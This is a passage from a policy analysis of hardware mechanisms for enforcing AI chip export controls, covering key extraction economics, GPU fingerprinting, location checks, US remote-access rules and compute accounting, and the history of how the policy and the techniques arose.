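Stealing keys also has to be profitable. Suppose a smuggler buys a chip for $30,000 and can sell it in China for $45,000. If one attempt in five to extract the key ruins the chip, the smuggler can expect an average of 0.8 × $45,000, or $36,000, per chip, and makes a profit only if each attempt costs less than $6,000. If one attempt in three ruined the chip, the smuggler would make nothing even if the attempts were free. Protection can therefore work without being unbreakable, as long as the attacker has to repeat the work on every chip. These figures are illustrative, and Petrie and Aarne say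 the real cost of defeating a good enclosure is difficult to estimate.

An open adversary, such as a state that has decided to break an agreement, does not mind being discovered, so a seal that reveals tampering would not deter it. Only a device that protects itself without an inspector could help. Brass and Aarne say this requires "provably secure" technology, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures available today. A state could assign thousands of specialists to the problem and then use a successful method on all its chips.

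A state that breaks an agreement secretly is a covert adversary, so surprise inspections, seals and foreign intelligence services can still constrain it. Petrie and Aarne warn that such a state might also have helped design the hardware and left a subtle flaw in it. For export controls, the more likely danger is that a state lends its laboratories to a smuggler. Even a shell company with two employees could then attack chips with far more skill than its own resources would allow.

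### Fingerprints instead of keys

The hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose would not rely on a stored key that could be stolen. Similar techniques have worried privacy researchers for years. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna, Durey and colleagues, 2022) showed that a website could tell identical GPUs apart by small differences in the speed of their processing units.

Tee and Happel's program makes a GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it finds there, which shows its place in the order. Small manufacturing differences affect the order, so the results differ from chip to chip and can serve as a fingerprint. A number called a seed sets random delays in the race, and each seed gives a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record a chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it. Later, a trusted server would send the chip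 one of those seeds, compare its answer with the record and time the reply. The server would use each seed only once, like the random numbers in an ordinary timed check.

To test the program, they ran it on 24 H200s rented from a cloud provider, ten times per GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They treated eight of every ten runs as the manufacturer's record and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs identified it every time.

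With so few GPUs, a perfect score leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the two-run method extends down to 98.5%, so the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, daily checks on a million honest chips would fail 15,000 of them each time. Tee and Happel also expect to need more runs per chip as the register grows.

They also always picked the closest match among the 24 GPUs on record. An enforcer would instead have to decide whether an answer came from one particular chip or from an unrecorded decoy of the same model. The accuracy figures do not measure how often such a decoy would be mistaken for that chip.

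The program's running time is a more basic problem for location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who finished 1% faster than expected would save 29 milliseconds. In that time a signal could travel 2,900 kilometres through fibre and back, and Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Johor. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner could gain time this way, and nobody has shown how to rule it out.

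Recording the fingerprints would also take time. A daily check for five years would use 1,825 seeds. At eight runs per seed, the manufacturer would have to spend almost 12 hours on each chip before selling it. Weekly checks would cut this to under two hours.

Tee and Happel did not test whether a fingerprint survives ageing, transport, restarts or large changes in temperature, or whether an owner could predict the answers by simulating the chip. They developed the program largely by trial and error because Nvidia keeps the details of its GPUs secret, so they cannot fully explain why it works. As a defence, they suggest writing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who had defeated the known ones might still be caught by a new one.

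Happel works at TamperSec and so has a commercial interest in persuading people that stored keys are vulnerable, though other researchers have reached the same conclusion. For now, fingerprints look more useful as an inspector's second proof of a chip's identity than as a replacement for keys in a timed check.

### What an update can add to chips already sold

A chipmaker can remotely change much of what a chip does after selling it, but it cannot remotely strengthen the casing or add a better place to store the key. The table shows what can be added at each stage, based mainly on Petrie and Aarne's estimates.

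| Change | What it can add | What it leaves weak | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the server | Signed records of jobs and location reports | The owner can remove it | Partly available now |
| Firmware update | Timed replies and expiring licences | The chip's existing key storage and physical defences | As little as six months for location checks |
| Hardware added to existing machines | Seals, enclosures or a different network card | The owner may be able to separate it from the chip | 1–3 years for tamper evidence; 2–4 for a full flexHEG if integration is easy |
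| New chip design | Better-protected keys and a built-in security module | Chips already sold | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI development |

Firmware is harder for an owner to replace than ordinary software because many chips run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Some also block a return to older versions, so an owner cannot restore one with a known weakness. Because of the signing requirement, outsiders who want to add a location check need the chipmaker, or the maker of another component on the same board, to sign the update.

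Added hardware depends less on the chip designer. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which handles data passing between servers and which some large operators already supply themselves. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that one version of flexHEG could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. That period has passed, but publicly described prototypes seem to cover only parts of the design.

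Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a related system that rival states could add to existing data centres under an arms-control agreement. Cankaya asks specialists to point out mistakes in the draft. The hardware could be added to data centres already in use because both governments would have agreed to its installation. A smuggler would not agree, so for export controls the seller would have to fit the hardware before shipping.

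New chips would offer the best protection but take the longest to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the changes to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for developing leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chipmakers started in January 2027, older chips would stop being useful for that work between late 2030 and late 2034. BIS could require seals on exported servers sooner, because server builders could fit them before shipping, but it would need inspectors to check the seals.

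## Whether location matters when computing power can be rented

A customer in China may be able to use a chip abroad even if nobody can move or tamper with it. A Beijing company can send its training data to a data centre in Johor, train a model there and download it. Throughout the training, a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur would get fast, genuine replies from every chip, and an inspector would find every seal intact.

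China may get about as much computing power from this kind of rental as from smuggled chips. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that China is renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, and calculates that this would add about 60% to its advanced computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was 660,000. The 60% figure is less certain than the comparison with smuggling. It implies that China otherwise has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch's figures imply about 2 million, in which case the rented chips would add only a third.

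### What US law covers in December 2026

Until November 2026 most of this rental was legal. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network is not an export. BIS confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not get a licence to buy H100s could therefore rent them. The main exception, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, is that Americans who help train AI models may need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a company from an arms-embargoed country such as China.

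The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes the licence for a chip depend on who will use it remotely, without redefining rental as an export. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows the chip will go to a data centre providing a "significant volume" of computing power to firms with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Exporters and data-centre operators must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. BIS will judge applications case by case, so some large rentals may continue with its approval.

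Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS also uses to rate single chips. An H100 counts for about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. That many chips running at 40% of full speed for a year would perform almost 10²⁵ operations, which is close to the EU's threshold for systemic risk but far fewer than the largest training runs now use.

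The rule also covers later changes of use. If a Thai operator bought 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later offered 1,000 of them to a Chinese-owned company, it would need a licence even though the chips had not moved. Operators that already provided such a service have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster warns that BIS has made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier deployments, so companies may well dispute how far back the restrictions go.

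The rule does not cover all rentals. A Chinese company can still use a data centre that stays below the threshold. BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that decides which products or videos to show people. The rule applies to exports and transfers, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in Virginia.

### Proposals to make providers check their customers

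Researchers and officials had been trying to address remote access for three years before the November rule. In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme for companies that rent out computing power, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The Commerce Department proposed its own version in January 2024. Congress has since taken up the Remote Access Security Act and added remote-access language to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

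| Measure | Who checks whom | What triggers a report or licence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Providers check customers who use large amounts of computing power | A high-risk customer above a computing threshold | Proposal only |
| Commerce's 2024 proposal | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers identify every foreign customer | Knowledge that a foreign customer could be training a large model with malicious cyber uses | Apparently never finalised |
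| Remote Access Security Act | Left to Commerce | Left to Commerce | Passed the House; Senate version still pending in July |
| AI OVERWATCH language | No final text yet | No final text yet | Cleared to join the defence bill |
| November 2026 rule | Exporters and data-centre operators check customers and their owners | A licence requirement above 12 million units of processing performance | In force, open for comment until 19 January 2027 |

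Egan and Heim argued that the government can control rental more precisely than sales. A buyer keeps a chip permanently, whereas a cloud provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and cut it off at any time. They wanted the reporting threshold to move as technology improved, so that it would cover only developers of the most advanced models. Their scheme would also have given officials early warning of an unexpected jump in someone's capabilities, which chip export licences cannot provide.

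The Commerce proposal combined two duties that came from different presidential orders. The duty to identify foreign customers came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 in response to foreign hackers renting American servers. The duty to report training runs came from President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A provider would have had 15 days to report after learning of such a run. Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, removing the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order remained in effect, so Commerce could still have completed the identification requirement, but it does not seem to have done so.

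Even a final version would have missed much of the market, because it would have covered only American cloud providers and the foreign companies reselling their services. A Malaysian cloud company with its own Nvidia servers, for example, would not have had to identify its customers.

The Remote Access Security Act would cover such companies because it applies to chips under US export jurisdiction. The text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) would let Commerce require licences for remote access to any item under that jurisdiction if it determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce could write rules requiring providers to identify customers or report training runs, though the bill itself imposes no such requirements. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their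 approval.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a companion bill the previous month (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). In ARI's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), supporters urged the Senate to act, but the legislation was still moving through Congress at the end of July, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

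The House and Senate versions of the bill differ in scope. One supporter told the House that the bill concerned people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the House text refers only to "a foreign person". The Senate version names those countries and covers only "infrastructure as a service", in which the customer rents the machines and runs its own software on them. IAPS points out that the same customer could train a model on a managed platform, where the provider handles most of the software, and recommends covering such platforms too.

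The House wording is broad enough to cover finished software, and so possibly access to AI models. Commerce has already used other export powers to require Anthropic to get a licence before foreigners could receive two of its models. IAPS thinks Congress could use the bill to spell out what BIS may and may not do in such cases. That seems wiser than leaving BIS's power over AI models to be inferred from a bill about renting chips.

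The AI OVERWATCH Act moved closer to passage in July, when Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's defence bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. Faisal wrote on 4 December that the version cleared for the final package also targets Chinese AI firms' remote use of chips in overseas data centres, with language that McCormick backs. Without the text, it is unclear whether the remote-use provision would ban some rentals outright or, like the Remote Access Security Act, leave the details to Commerce. It is also unclear whether it would expire with the bill's 18-month ban on chip sales.

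A statute would be useful even with the November rule in force. BIS maintained for 17 years that computing over a network was not an export, and a company that lost business under the new rule could quote that position in court.

### Counting a customer's computing

To enforce a limit on rented computing, someone has to measure it. Compute accounting means recording how much computing power a customer or a training run has used. Avellar and Grunewald use this formula:

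operations = number of chips × seconds in use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and utilisation is 40%. The total is 10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. This is three times the EU's threshold but less than a third of the one in Biden's order.

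| Term | Value | What the provider knows |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | Sees it in its allocation logs |
| Time | 90 days | Sees it in its billing records, though some chips may sit idle |
| Peak speed | 10¹⁵ operations per second | Knows the chip model, but may not know the number format |
| Utilisation | 40% | Must usually estimate it from a default, or from monitoring or power data |

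The last two terms can change the total considerably. It would be 2.3 × 10²⁵ at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10²⁵ at 50%. An H100 is also about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a provider that wrongly assumed the 16-bit format could record half the true figure. The estimate is precise enough to distinguish a very large training run from a university project, but not to decide close cases.

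The November rule avoids both problems. Total processing performance already accounts for the bit length of the numbers, so the choice of format matters little. The rule also counts the capacity a customer can use, whether or not the customer uses it, so an operator only needs to know how many chips of each kind its Chinese-owned customers can use. However, the rule treats a customer with 700 H100s the same after a week as after two years, so BIS learns nothing about the total amount of computation.

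### Splitting the work

A customer can get around a limit on total operations by changing providers. Suppose each provider must report any customer who exceeds 10²⁵ operations. A customer could rent 10,000 chips from each of four companies in turn, for 22.5 days each. Each company would count about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations and have nothing to report. Between rentals, the customer would only have to copy the partly trained model. If a partly trained model with a trillion parameters takes up 12 terabytes, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in less than three hours.

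The November threshold would apply to this customer at every data centre it used, because 10,000 H100s are 13 times the limit. To stay under the limit, the customer would have to spread the chips out, for example by renting about 715 from each of 14 data centres. Training across so many sites is slow and has worked so far mainly for fairly small models. BIS also adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres that share resources and balance their workloads, which should stop a single operator from avoiding the limit by splitting a customer's chips among its own buildings. It is less clear whether the rule would cover unrelated companies whose chips the customer connects itself.

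A regulator should therefore record both capacity and total use, and add up each across providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information, much as banks do to detect fraud. Competitors may be reluctant to show each other their customer lists, so each provider could instead report to BIS, which would add up the totals. Either way, the totals are correct only if providers identify each customer by its ultimate owner, which requires KYC checks. Otherwise, four shell companies with the same owner would look like four modest customers, even within one cloud.

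### Audits of provisioned computing power

Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which the provider would link its allocation logs and billing records to each customer, apply the formula and add up the customer's jobs. It would then check the total against the chip-hours it billed. Twice a year it would send the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor. To limit the burden, the audits could cover only customers in places with a high risk of forbidden use who exceed a set number of chip-hours in a quarter. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive.

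Most of the evidence would come from the company under audit, so an operator willing to hide a customer could leave that customer out of the logs. Electricity bills would be a useful outside check. A building with 10,000 H100s draws roughly 10 megawatts when the chips are busy. If the operator reported that half the chips had been idle all quarter but the utility had billed for nearly full power, the auditor would have good reason to investigate further.

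The totals would also not show what the customer had used the chips for. That matters less for the November threshold, which treats training and ordinary use of a model alike, but it still matters for the recommender-system exemption, which depends on use. A Chinese video company could rent 5,000 chips for recommending videos but use half of them to train a chatbot.

Without reading anyone's data, cloud providers can observe some differences between training a model and running it for users. When thousands of chips train a model together, they exchange updates constantly and their power use rises and falls in step. Chips running a chatbot are busiest when its users are awake. In 2022, researchers at MIT released labelled monitoring logs from a university cluster so that others could try to recognise jobs from their processor and memory use. More recent work tries to do so from an H200 chip's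 electric current. Neither project tested this on a commercial cloud with thousands of chips and a customer determined to mislead the provider.

Reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the training of leading models, makes training harder to detect. A model spends most of that process producing answers for grading, and the resulting chip activity looks a lot like serving customers. Recommender systems also need training, so even a perfect test for training would not show whether the exemption applied. For now, BIS would probably learn more by asking the video company how many users it has and working out how many chips it needs to serve them.

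### Privacy, cost and foreign clouds

Cloud customers worry that a provider required to watch for forbidden training will read their code and data. None of the counting methods requires this, since they rely on identity, ownership and chip-hours, which a provider largely needs for billing anyway. The totals are still sensitive, because a rival who knew that a company had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations last quarter could guess the size of its next model. Many foreign companies would not want the US government to know their totals either. Reporting only above a high threshold would limit the exposure. Nearly all customers at that scale are companies, so personal data is a smaller concern than it was under the 2024 proposal.

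The cost objection was also much stronger against that proposal. It set no minimum size, so a provider would have had to identify even a foreign student renting one small server. By contrast, the large AI rental in the worked example comes to 21.6 million chip-hours, or $43 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. A $10,000 investigation of the customer's ownership would add about 0.02%.

If only American cloud providers must identify their customers, they could lose business to foreign competitors, since a Chinese developer can rent the same Nvidia chips from a Malaysian provider. The November rule applies to the chips themselves, so the Malaysian provider has the same duties as Amazon would have in Malaysia. BIS adds that it will consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion. Customers could still move to a cloud built on Huawei chips, though Huawei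 cannot yet supply enough to replace Nvidia's on a large scale.

The providers will lose revenue. Some, including Megaspeed, have built much of their business on Chinese customers, and a licence that takes months may be as bad for them as a refusal. Others may see an advantage in being easy to check. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is developing a framework meant to show how customers use its computing power. Avellar and Grunewald think audits of this kind could support that framework.

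### What a location mandate achieves if rental stays open

If Chinese developers could still rent computing power abroad, a location mandate would change where they do their computing more than how much they do. If location checks had prevented half the smuggling in Epoch's median estimate, or 330,000 H100-equivalents, and the buyers had rented the same amount in Malaysia instead, they would have had as much computing power as before. At least some of them would very likely have done so, since 670,000 H100-equivalents were already available for rent.

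The United States would still have gained some control, because rented chips can be cut off in a crisis, while smuggled chips in Shenzhen will run until they wear out. The provider also keeps records that investigators can demand. A Chinese military laboratory would presumably hesitate to send secret data to a data centre whose owner depends on the US government for its next shipment of chips. But these advantages mostly apply to future use. A customer who has finished training can download the model and keep it even if the provider closes the account the next day.

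Some dangerous work would escape both kinds of control. Avellar and Grunewald caution that certain uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional computing power, so a determined group could get enough at home, from smugglers, or by keeping its rentals below any threshold.

The mandate is considerably more useful with an enforced limit on remote access. A Chinese company that BIS will not allow to rent 5,000 chips has a stronger reason to smuggle them, and a location check makes smuggling harder. The check would also help with the audits, because an auditor who knows that a building holds 10,000 working chips can calculate that it can supply 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days and ask the operator to account for all of them.

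## Whether the policy or the technique came first

In October 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that companies renting out computing power should check their largest customers. That same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public what further rules such companies needed, and how they could tell that a customer was developing a large AI model. The dates do not show whether either influenced the other. It is equally unclear whether export controls led researchers to look for ways of checking chips, or whether researchers who already wanted such checks found a use for them in export controls.

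Whether the policy or the technique came first depends on which stage of the technique's development one dates. The component techniques, such as timed replies and signed proofs of identity, had to exist first. Then someone had to propose using them on AI chips, and a company had to build a product that a data centre could install.

| Date | Event | Main purpose at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Cryptographers publish distance bounding | Stopping impostors at a door |
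| 2004 | Researchers locate internet computers by signal delay | Finding where a computer is |
| 2013 | Researchers use signal delay on cloud storage | Checking that a provider keeps data where it promised |
| March 2022 | Nvidia announces the H100, with attestation | Protecting cloud customers' data |
| October 2022 | BIS announces the first AI chip controls | Limiting China's military and surveillance uses |
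| March 2023 | Shavit publishes a scheme for monitoring training | Verifying rules and treaties on AI |
| October 2023 | BIS asks for hardware that limits clusters | Exempting some chips from the controls |
| January 2024 | CNAS and RAND publish their reports | Improving export controls |
| 2024 | Brass and Aarne publish their location paper | Catching smuggled chips |
| May 2025 | Senator Cotton introduces the Chip Security Act | Detecting diversion |
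| December 2025 | Nvidia announces its monitoring software | Maintaining large groups of chips |
| November 2026 | Nvidia says it will require the software of foreign neoclouds | Complying with export controls |

### Techniques made for other problems

Distance bounding was designed for places like the entrance to a building. A visitor's card could prove its identity with a secret key, but an impostor at the door could relay the lock's challenge to the real card elsewhere and send back its reply. With distance bounding, the lock sends the challenge bit by bit and measures how long each reply takes, which limits how far away the card can be.

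A smuggler could try the same trick by leaving a computer in Johor to forward challenges to a chip in Shenzhen. The 2,600-kilometre detour would add at least 26 milliseconds to the round trip at fibre speed. A lock that checks whether a card is within three metres has to measure a delay of about 20 nanoseconds, which is more than a million times shorter. Locating a chip to within a country therefore requires much less precise timing, which ordinary servers and internet connections can provide.

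Researchers who wanted to locate computers on the internet also used signal delay. In 2004, Gueye and colleagues had landmarks time messages to one another to learn how delay related to distance. Others, including Gondree and Peterson in 2013, wanted to check where cloud providers kept their customers' data, in case a provider had promised to store it in one country and moved it somewhere cheaper. Brass and Aarne write in their IAPS paper that most delay-based schemes come from this kind of work, and that academic work on locating remote assets mostly ignores deliberate attempts to hide a location. Brass and Aarne could reuse the timing method, but they had to work out for themselves how well it would work against smugglers.

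Signed proofs of identity, known as attestation, come from trusted computing, in which a security module certifies the machine that contains it. PC makers began adopting such modules in the early 2000s, and many multiplayer games now use them to prevent cheating, according to CNAS. Nvidia built attestation into the H100 so that a company renting the chip could check that its data was protected, even from the chip's owner. Nvidia announced the H100 about five months before the US government ordered it to stop selling its best AI chips to China. Since a major design change takes two to three years, Nvidia's engineers had probably settled on the feature by 2020. It was easy to reuse for export controls because, like confidential computing, they have to work even when the machine's owner can't be trusted.

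Companies had also restricted how people used products after buying them. Mobile networks can refuse a phone that its owner has reported stolen, because every phone has a unique number, and many printers reject cartridges sold for another region. In 2021, more than a year before the export controls, Nvidia limited how fast its RTX 3060 gaming card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It did this for commercial reasons, to keep miners from buying up the supply. Shavit cites a news report that one of Nvidia's own drivers removed the limit and the company had to reinstate it.

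CSIS's *Trusted Chips* describes secure and governable AI chips as an expansion of the older idea of trusted microcontrollers. It adds that some policymakers have proposed using "trusted" semiconductors as a trade remedy, so officials have found trade uses for chip security more than once.

### What the researchers said they wanted

Researchers were studying how to verify AI treaties before the United States restricted AI chips. Shavit's list of earlier work includes Matt Mittelsteadt's 2021 study of ways to ensure compliance with AI arms control. Shavit's paper appeared five months after the first controls, but Shavit mentioned them mainly as an example of an overly broad restriction. Shavit modeled the proposal on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and aimed to verify rules on dangerous training runs. Shavit noted, however, that Western governments would probably have to track chips through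 the supply chain anyway to enforce their export controls.

A month later, Baker (2023) examined the nuclear precedent more closely in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker found that the strongest verification system for each main kind of nuclear treaty had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. The strong systems had all grown out of weaker ones. Nuclear inspectors, for example, began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. Baker therefore explicitly recommended having the technique ready before the policy, by building an incomplete system for AI early, with legal powers and precedents that would let officials close the gaps quickly "if and when the political will arises".

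In 2024 the stated aims became more varied. CNAS presented export enforcement as the most promising near-term use of its proposals, with international AI agreements to follow. Brass and Aarne's location paper aimed to help officials catch smugglers. But the *Interim Report* by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) justified flexHEG by the need for international AI governance, and the accompanying *Memo* (2024) cited the growing potential for catastrophic misuse. Onni Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report, the location paper and the *Interim Report*, so the stated aims differed even within one researcher's work. By December, in CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), Tim Fist and two colleagues were again starting from the difficulty of targeting chip controls well.

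Stated motives are imperfect evidence, because a think tank that wants the White House to act will stress what the White House already cares about. The designs may be a better guide. Checking which country a chip is in is useful mainly when the law treats countries differently, and a record of how much computing a training run used does little to catch a smuggler. This suggests that export controls prompted the work on location, while concern about dangerous AI prompted Shavit's snapshots and flexHEG. Operating licences and limits on connections could serve either purpose.

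### What BIS asked for in 2023

In section D.2 of its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited proposals for hardware that would stop buyers from combining controlled chips into clusters large enough to train models "with capabilities of concern". It suggested that it could exempt this hardware from the controls on advanced chips and the computers containing them. Its example was a set of up to 256 AI chips with fast links to one another, but with the connection to anything outside the set limited to one gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device would sign its messages to the others with a private key kept in tamperproof circuitry. BIS wanted designs that would be hard to circumvent, along with estimates of their cost, development time and likely demand.

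BIS did not mention location in this question, so its request shows that the US government wanted hardware solutions by 2023, but not that it wanted location verification, which Congress later tried to require.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the deadline for comments to 17 January 2024. CNAS published its report nine days before the new deadline, and RAND published its own within days of it. RAND's subtitle repeats the heading of the bureau's question almost word for word, including the code numbers of the controlled items, so the question almost certainly prompted that report. CNAS cited the same question as a sign of official interest and told chip companies that acting early could give them better access to restricted markets.

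It is much less clear who influenced BIS. The bureau already had reason to think about the links between chips, because its 2022 controls had covered only chips with very fast links. Nvidia had responded by selling China the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links. BIS's example of private keys in tamperproof circuitry resembles the hardware security that Shavit described seven months earlier, but such circuitry is standard in the security industry, and BIS did not name a source.

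The chip industry quickly saw where BIS's question might lead. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) used the phrase "on-chip governance" and warned that such functions would deter foreign buyers, who might fear surveillance by the US government. The association also thought it highly unlikely that anyone could track semiconductors this way, because the industry ships more than a trillion a year. That figure includes the cheap chips in toasters and cars. The world has about 20 million leading AI chips, or one for every 50,000 semiconductors shipped in a year. BIS had asked about the size of clusters and had not raised tracking. The association submitted its comments 16 months before Senator Cotton introduced a bill to require chip tracking.

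### Who paid for the research

Nvidia itself paid for attestation because it expected customers to want confidential computing. The funding of the early policy research is harder to trace. Shavit, who was at Harvard, thanks 20 people for their comments but names no funder, and Brass and Aarne do not name one either.

The clearest source of public money for the more ambitious designs is British. Two of the four people who wrote the *Interim Report* in August 2024 worked for ARIA, which had no role in enforcing American export controls. The later trials of destroying GPUs to protect their keys had charitable funding. CNAS (2024), quoting a Wired article, describes a demonstration from November 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute and a start-up called Mithril Security used an Intel processor's security module to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. The institute is a non-profit that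 works on threats to humanity's survival. The demonstration came only weeks after BIS asked its question, but it protected a model and did not limit clusters.

There is less sign of funding from the US agencies responsible for export controls. In January 2024 CNAS was still recommending that the National Institute of Standards and Technology help organise and fund research outside the chip companies. To encourage work inside the companies without spending public money, CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department promise chipmakers better access to export markets if they added certain security features. The department might, for example, relax its presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. When BIS relaxed that presumption for the H200 two years later, its main conditions concerned quantities, customers and testing, not new security features in the chip.

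The known funding for flexHEG and the GPU trials is therefore more consistent with a concern about AI than with one about smuggling. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a grant to a think tank often supports a whole programme and may not appear in any one paper. Grant applications from before October 2022 would be better evidence, since they would show what the researchers planned to study before the controls existed.

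### Three accounts of cause and effect

One account is that policy prompted the research. Before the autumn of 2022, the US government had little reason to track AI chips abroad. The controls made each chip's location, owner and use legally important, and smuggling showed that paperwork could not establish them reliably. BIS then asked for hardware solutions and hinted at a commercial reward. RAND responded directly to the request, and Brass and Aarne cited it when explaining how location checks could support the controls. Congress took up location verification after further reports of diversion. On this account, without the controls, timed replies would have remained a tool for checking cloud storage, and few people outside cloud computing would have cared about Nvidia's attestation.

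A detailed plan, written before September 2022, for locating AI chips would be strong evidence against this account, but none appears to have surfaced. Interest in AI arms control predated the chip controls, though, and a treaty would also have needed a register of chips and some idea of where they were. Shavit and Baker both proposed tracking chips for that reason. Without the controls, researchers would probably still have studied how to verify what AI chips were doing, though with less urgency and less interest in national borders.

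Another account is that researchers already had the idea and supplied the policy. Many of them knew one another. Shavit's acknowledgements include Baker, Fist and Heim, and Brass and Aarne also thank Fist and Heim. Fist helped write the CNAS report, and Heim worked on both RAND's report and the scheme for checking cloud customers. A small group with ideas about verifying AI training could have seen that export controls were a more immediate use for the same hardware. The first version of the Chip Security Act supports this account, because it required Commerce to study "workload verification". Finding a smuggled chip does not require knowing what it computes, but enforcing rules on AI training might. Without the researchers, Congress might have settled for more inspectors and heavier penalties.

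Early drafts of the bill and the correspondence of the congressional staff who wrote them would test this account. It would be much weaker if the staff got the idea from Nvidia's engineers, from companies that track their own equipment, or from the way people find lost phones. Representative Foster had designed chips himself and did not need a think tank to explain what they could do. The drafters also removed workload verification within about two months, which would be surprising if the researchers' wider aims were driving the bill, although industry lobbying could also explain the removal. The existence of a ready idea doesn't explain the timing either, since researchers had been working on AI verification for years before Congress proposed any such mandate.

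The third possibility is that policy and research drove each other. Shavit used the 2022 controls as an example, RAND took up a question from BIS, and the reports of 2024 gave officials mechanisms to discuss. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, published the same month as the first Chip Security Act, cites RAND's work and a bipartisan Senate working group of 2024 as signs of growing interest in the subject. The designers of flexHEG looked to the AI Diffusion Rule for early customers. On this view, the controls created government demand for the research, which gave officials more reason to believe that hardware could help.

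This account can fit almost any sequence of events, so it is useful only if it identifies cases in which one side changed what the other did next. RAND's report is one such case. The evidence for the next step is much weaker. BIS asked for hardware that limited clusters, but no chipmaker appears to have sold a product designed to meet that request, and BIS did not create the exemption. Congress then pursued location verification instead. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could also explain much of the timing. It made rapid AI progress visible to both officials and researchers, so both groups might have become more interested in AI chips without influencing each other much.

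The component techniques came before the policy, in some cases by decades, and their inventors were trying to solve other problems. No single account explains how they came to be applied to AI chips. Policy seems to have prompted the work on chip location, while the idea of verifying AI training came from people interested in treaties and dangerous AI. The view that policy and technique shaped each other fits best for limits on connections, where BIS already had a partial design, asked for better ones and got a detailed answer from RAND.

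### Whether Nvidia followed the bill or its customers

Nvidia's monitoring software came after the Chip Security Act, but this doesn't show that the bill prompted it. By December 2025 the company had been demonstrating the location feature privately for months. It probably had a working version by the autumn, and the project could already have been under way when the bill appeared in May.

Customer demand can explain much of the software, because data-centre operators had reason to want a maintenance tool whatever Congress did. But an operator normally knows which country its servers are in and does not need Nvidia to estimate it from signal delays. The location estimate makes more sense as a way to convince someone else, such as BIS, of where the servers are. Theft is a possible exception, as with Alphabet's reported tracking of its own chips. Some customers may also have wanted the feature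 to prove they were complying with export rules, but that demand would also have come from policy.

The bill was only one source of political pressure. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location features, and press reports of smuggling had been embarrassing Nvidia for some time. The company could reasonably have expected an optional tool to weaken the case for a mandatory one. An internal plan from before May 2025 that already included the timed location check would show that the bill did not prompt the feature, but the export controls, by then more than two years old, could still have influenced it.

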